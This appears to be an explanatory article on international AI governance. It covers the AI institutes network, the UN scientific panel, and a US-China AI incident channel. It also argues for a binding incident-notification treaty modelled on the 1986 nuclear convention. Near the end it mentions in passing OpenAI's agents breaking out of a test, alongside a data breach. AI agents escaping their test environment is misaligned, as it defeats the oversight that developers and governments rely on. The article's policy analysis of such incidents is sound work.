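Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States founded a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name. In joint exercises, members have run the same tests on the same models, mainly to improve the tests and find out why results differed. Some of the tests, run in several languages, covered how well AI agents protect sensitive information and whether they help with fraud or cyberattacks. The exercises are useful preparation for any of the three arrangements, but the network can't make a developer submit a model, and China was not among the founders.

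Both the United States and China belong to SC 42, the international committee on AI standards, but its standards are voluntary.

The United Nations has created a 40-member scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 over American opposition. The panel can assess evidence but not issue rules, and its mandate excludes military AI.

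The newest arrangement is a direct channel between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents. The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). They then agreed to the channel and to a further exchange (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, in which the White House said the exchange would take place "by November 2026" and China's State Council said "in November 2026".

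It is unclear whether the exchange took place. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, said both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November, but no news of the meeting or a postponement appears to have come out by early December. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but Caixin still described the exchange as due that month on 24 November, so their conversation evidently didn't count as the exchange.

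Bessent said that the United States and China expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. An incident channel is supposed to let each government warn the other quickly, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

A government can share only what it knows. OpenAI's security team didn't record the Medicare breach until August, and even then no federal law required the company to tell the US government. So even with a fully staffed channel for alerting other governments, US officials would have had nothing to send for most of the summer.

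After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced a further understanding that humans must take part in any major military decision involving AI. No written statement included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry spoke only of keeping the technology under human control and didn't mention military limits, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports. Neither side has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). President Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024, which is clearer about what it forbids.

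### Whether binding agreement is out of reach

Sceptics of US-China coordination can point to the two governments' own positions. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), but Beijing has also proposed its own export controls on AI tools capable of hacking. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told The Straits Times that farm trade is much easier to settle than AI or chip controls (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

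They also have a strong historical example. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate, and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme for almost two decades. A country that kept an unverifiable promise about AI could likewise fall behind one that broke the same promise. On this view, a treaty that can't be verified is worse than none, because it restrains only the countries that comply with it.

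An agreement among just a handful of countries could cover most of the danger for a while, because only they have companies that can train the most advanced models. It would cover less as training gets cheaper and developers release the weights of more capable models. Governments can also act before they have a treaty. The EU's rules, for example, already apply to American and Chinese developers that sell models in Europe, whatever their own governments require.

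The sceptics are probably right that the United States and China won't accept binding limits on AI training in the next few years, but their case against narrower agreements is weaker. In April 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the explosion at Chernobyl until Swedish monitors had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments on both sides of the Cold War adopted a binding convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. The convention didn't require any country to give up reactors or weapons, and every country could see that fallout from another accident might reach it.

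An equivalent for AI would need a definition of a serious incident, a deadline for reporting it and domestic laws that require developers to tell their governments. Compliance would also be harder to check. Sweden could detect Soviet radiation from its own territory, but another country could not have detected OpenAI's agents breaking out of a test unless they had reached a computer there.
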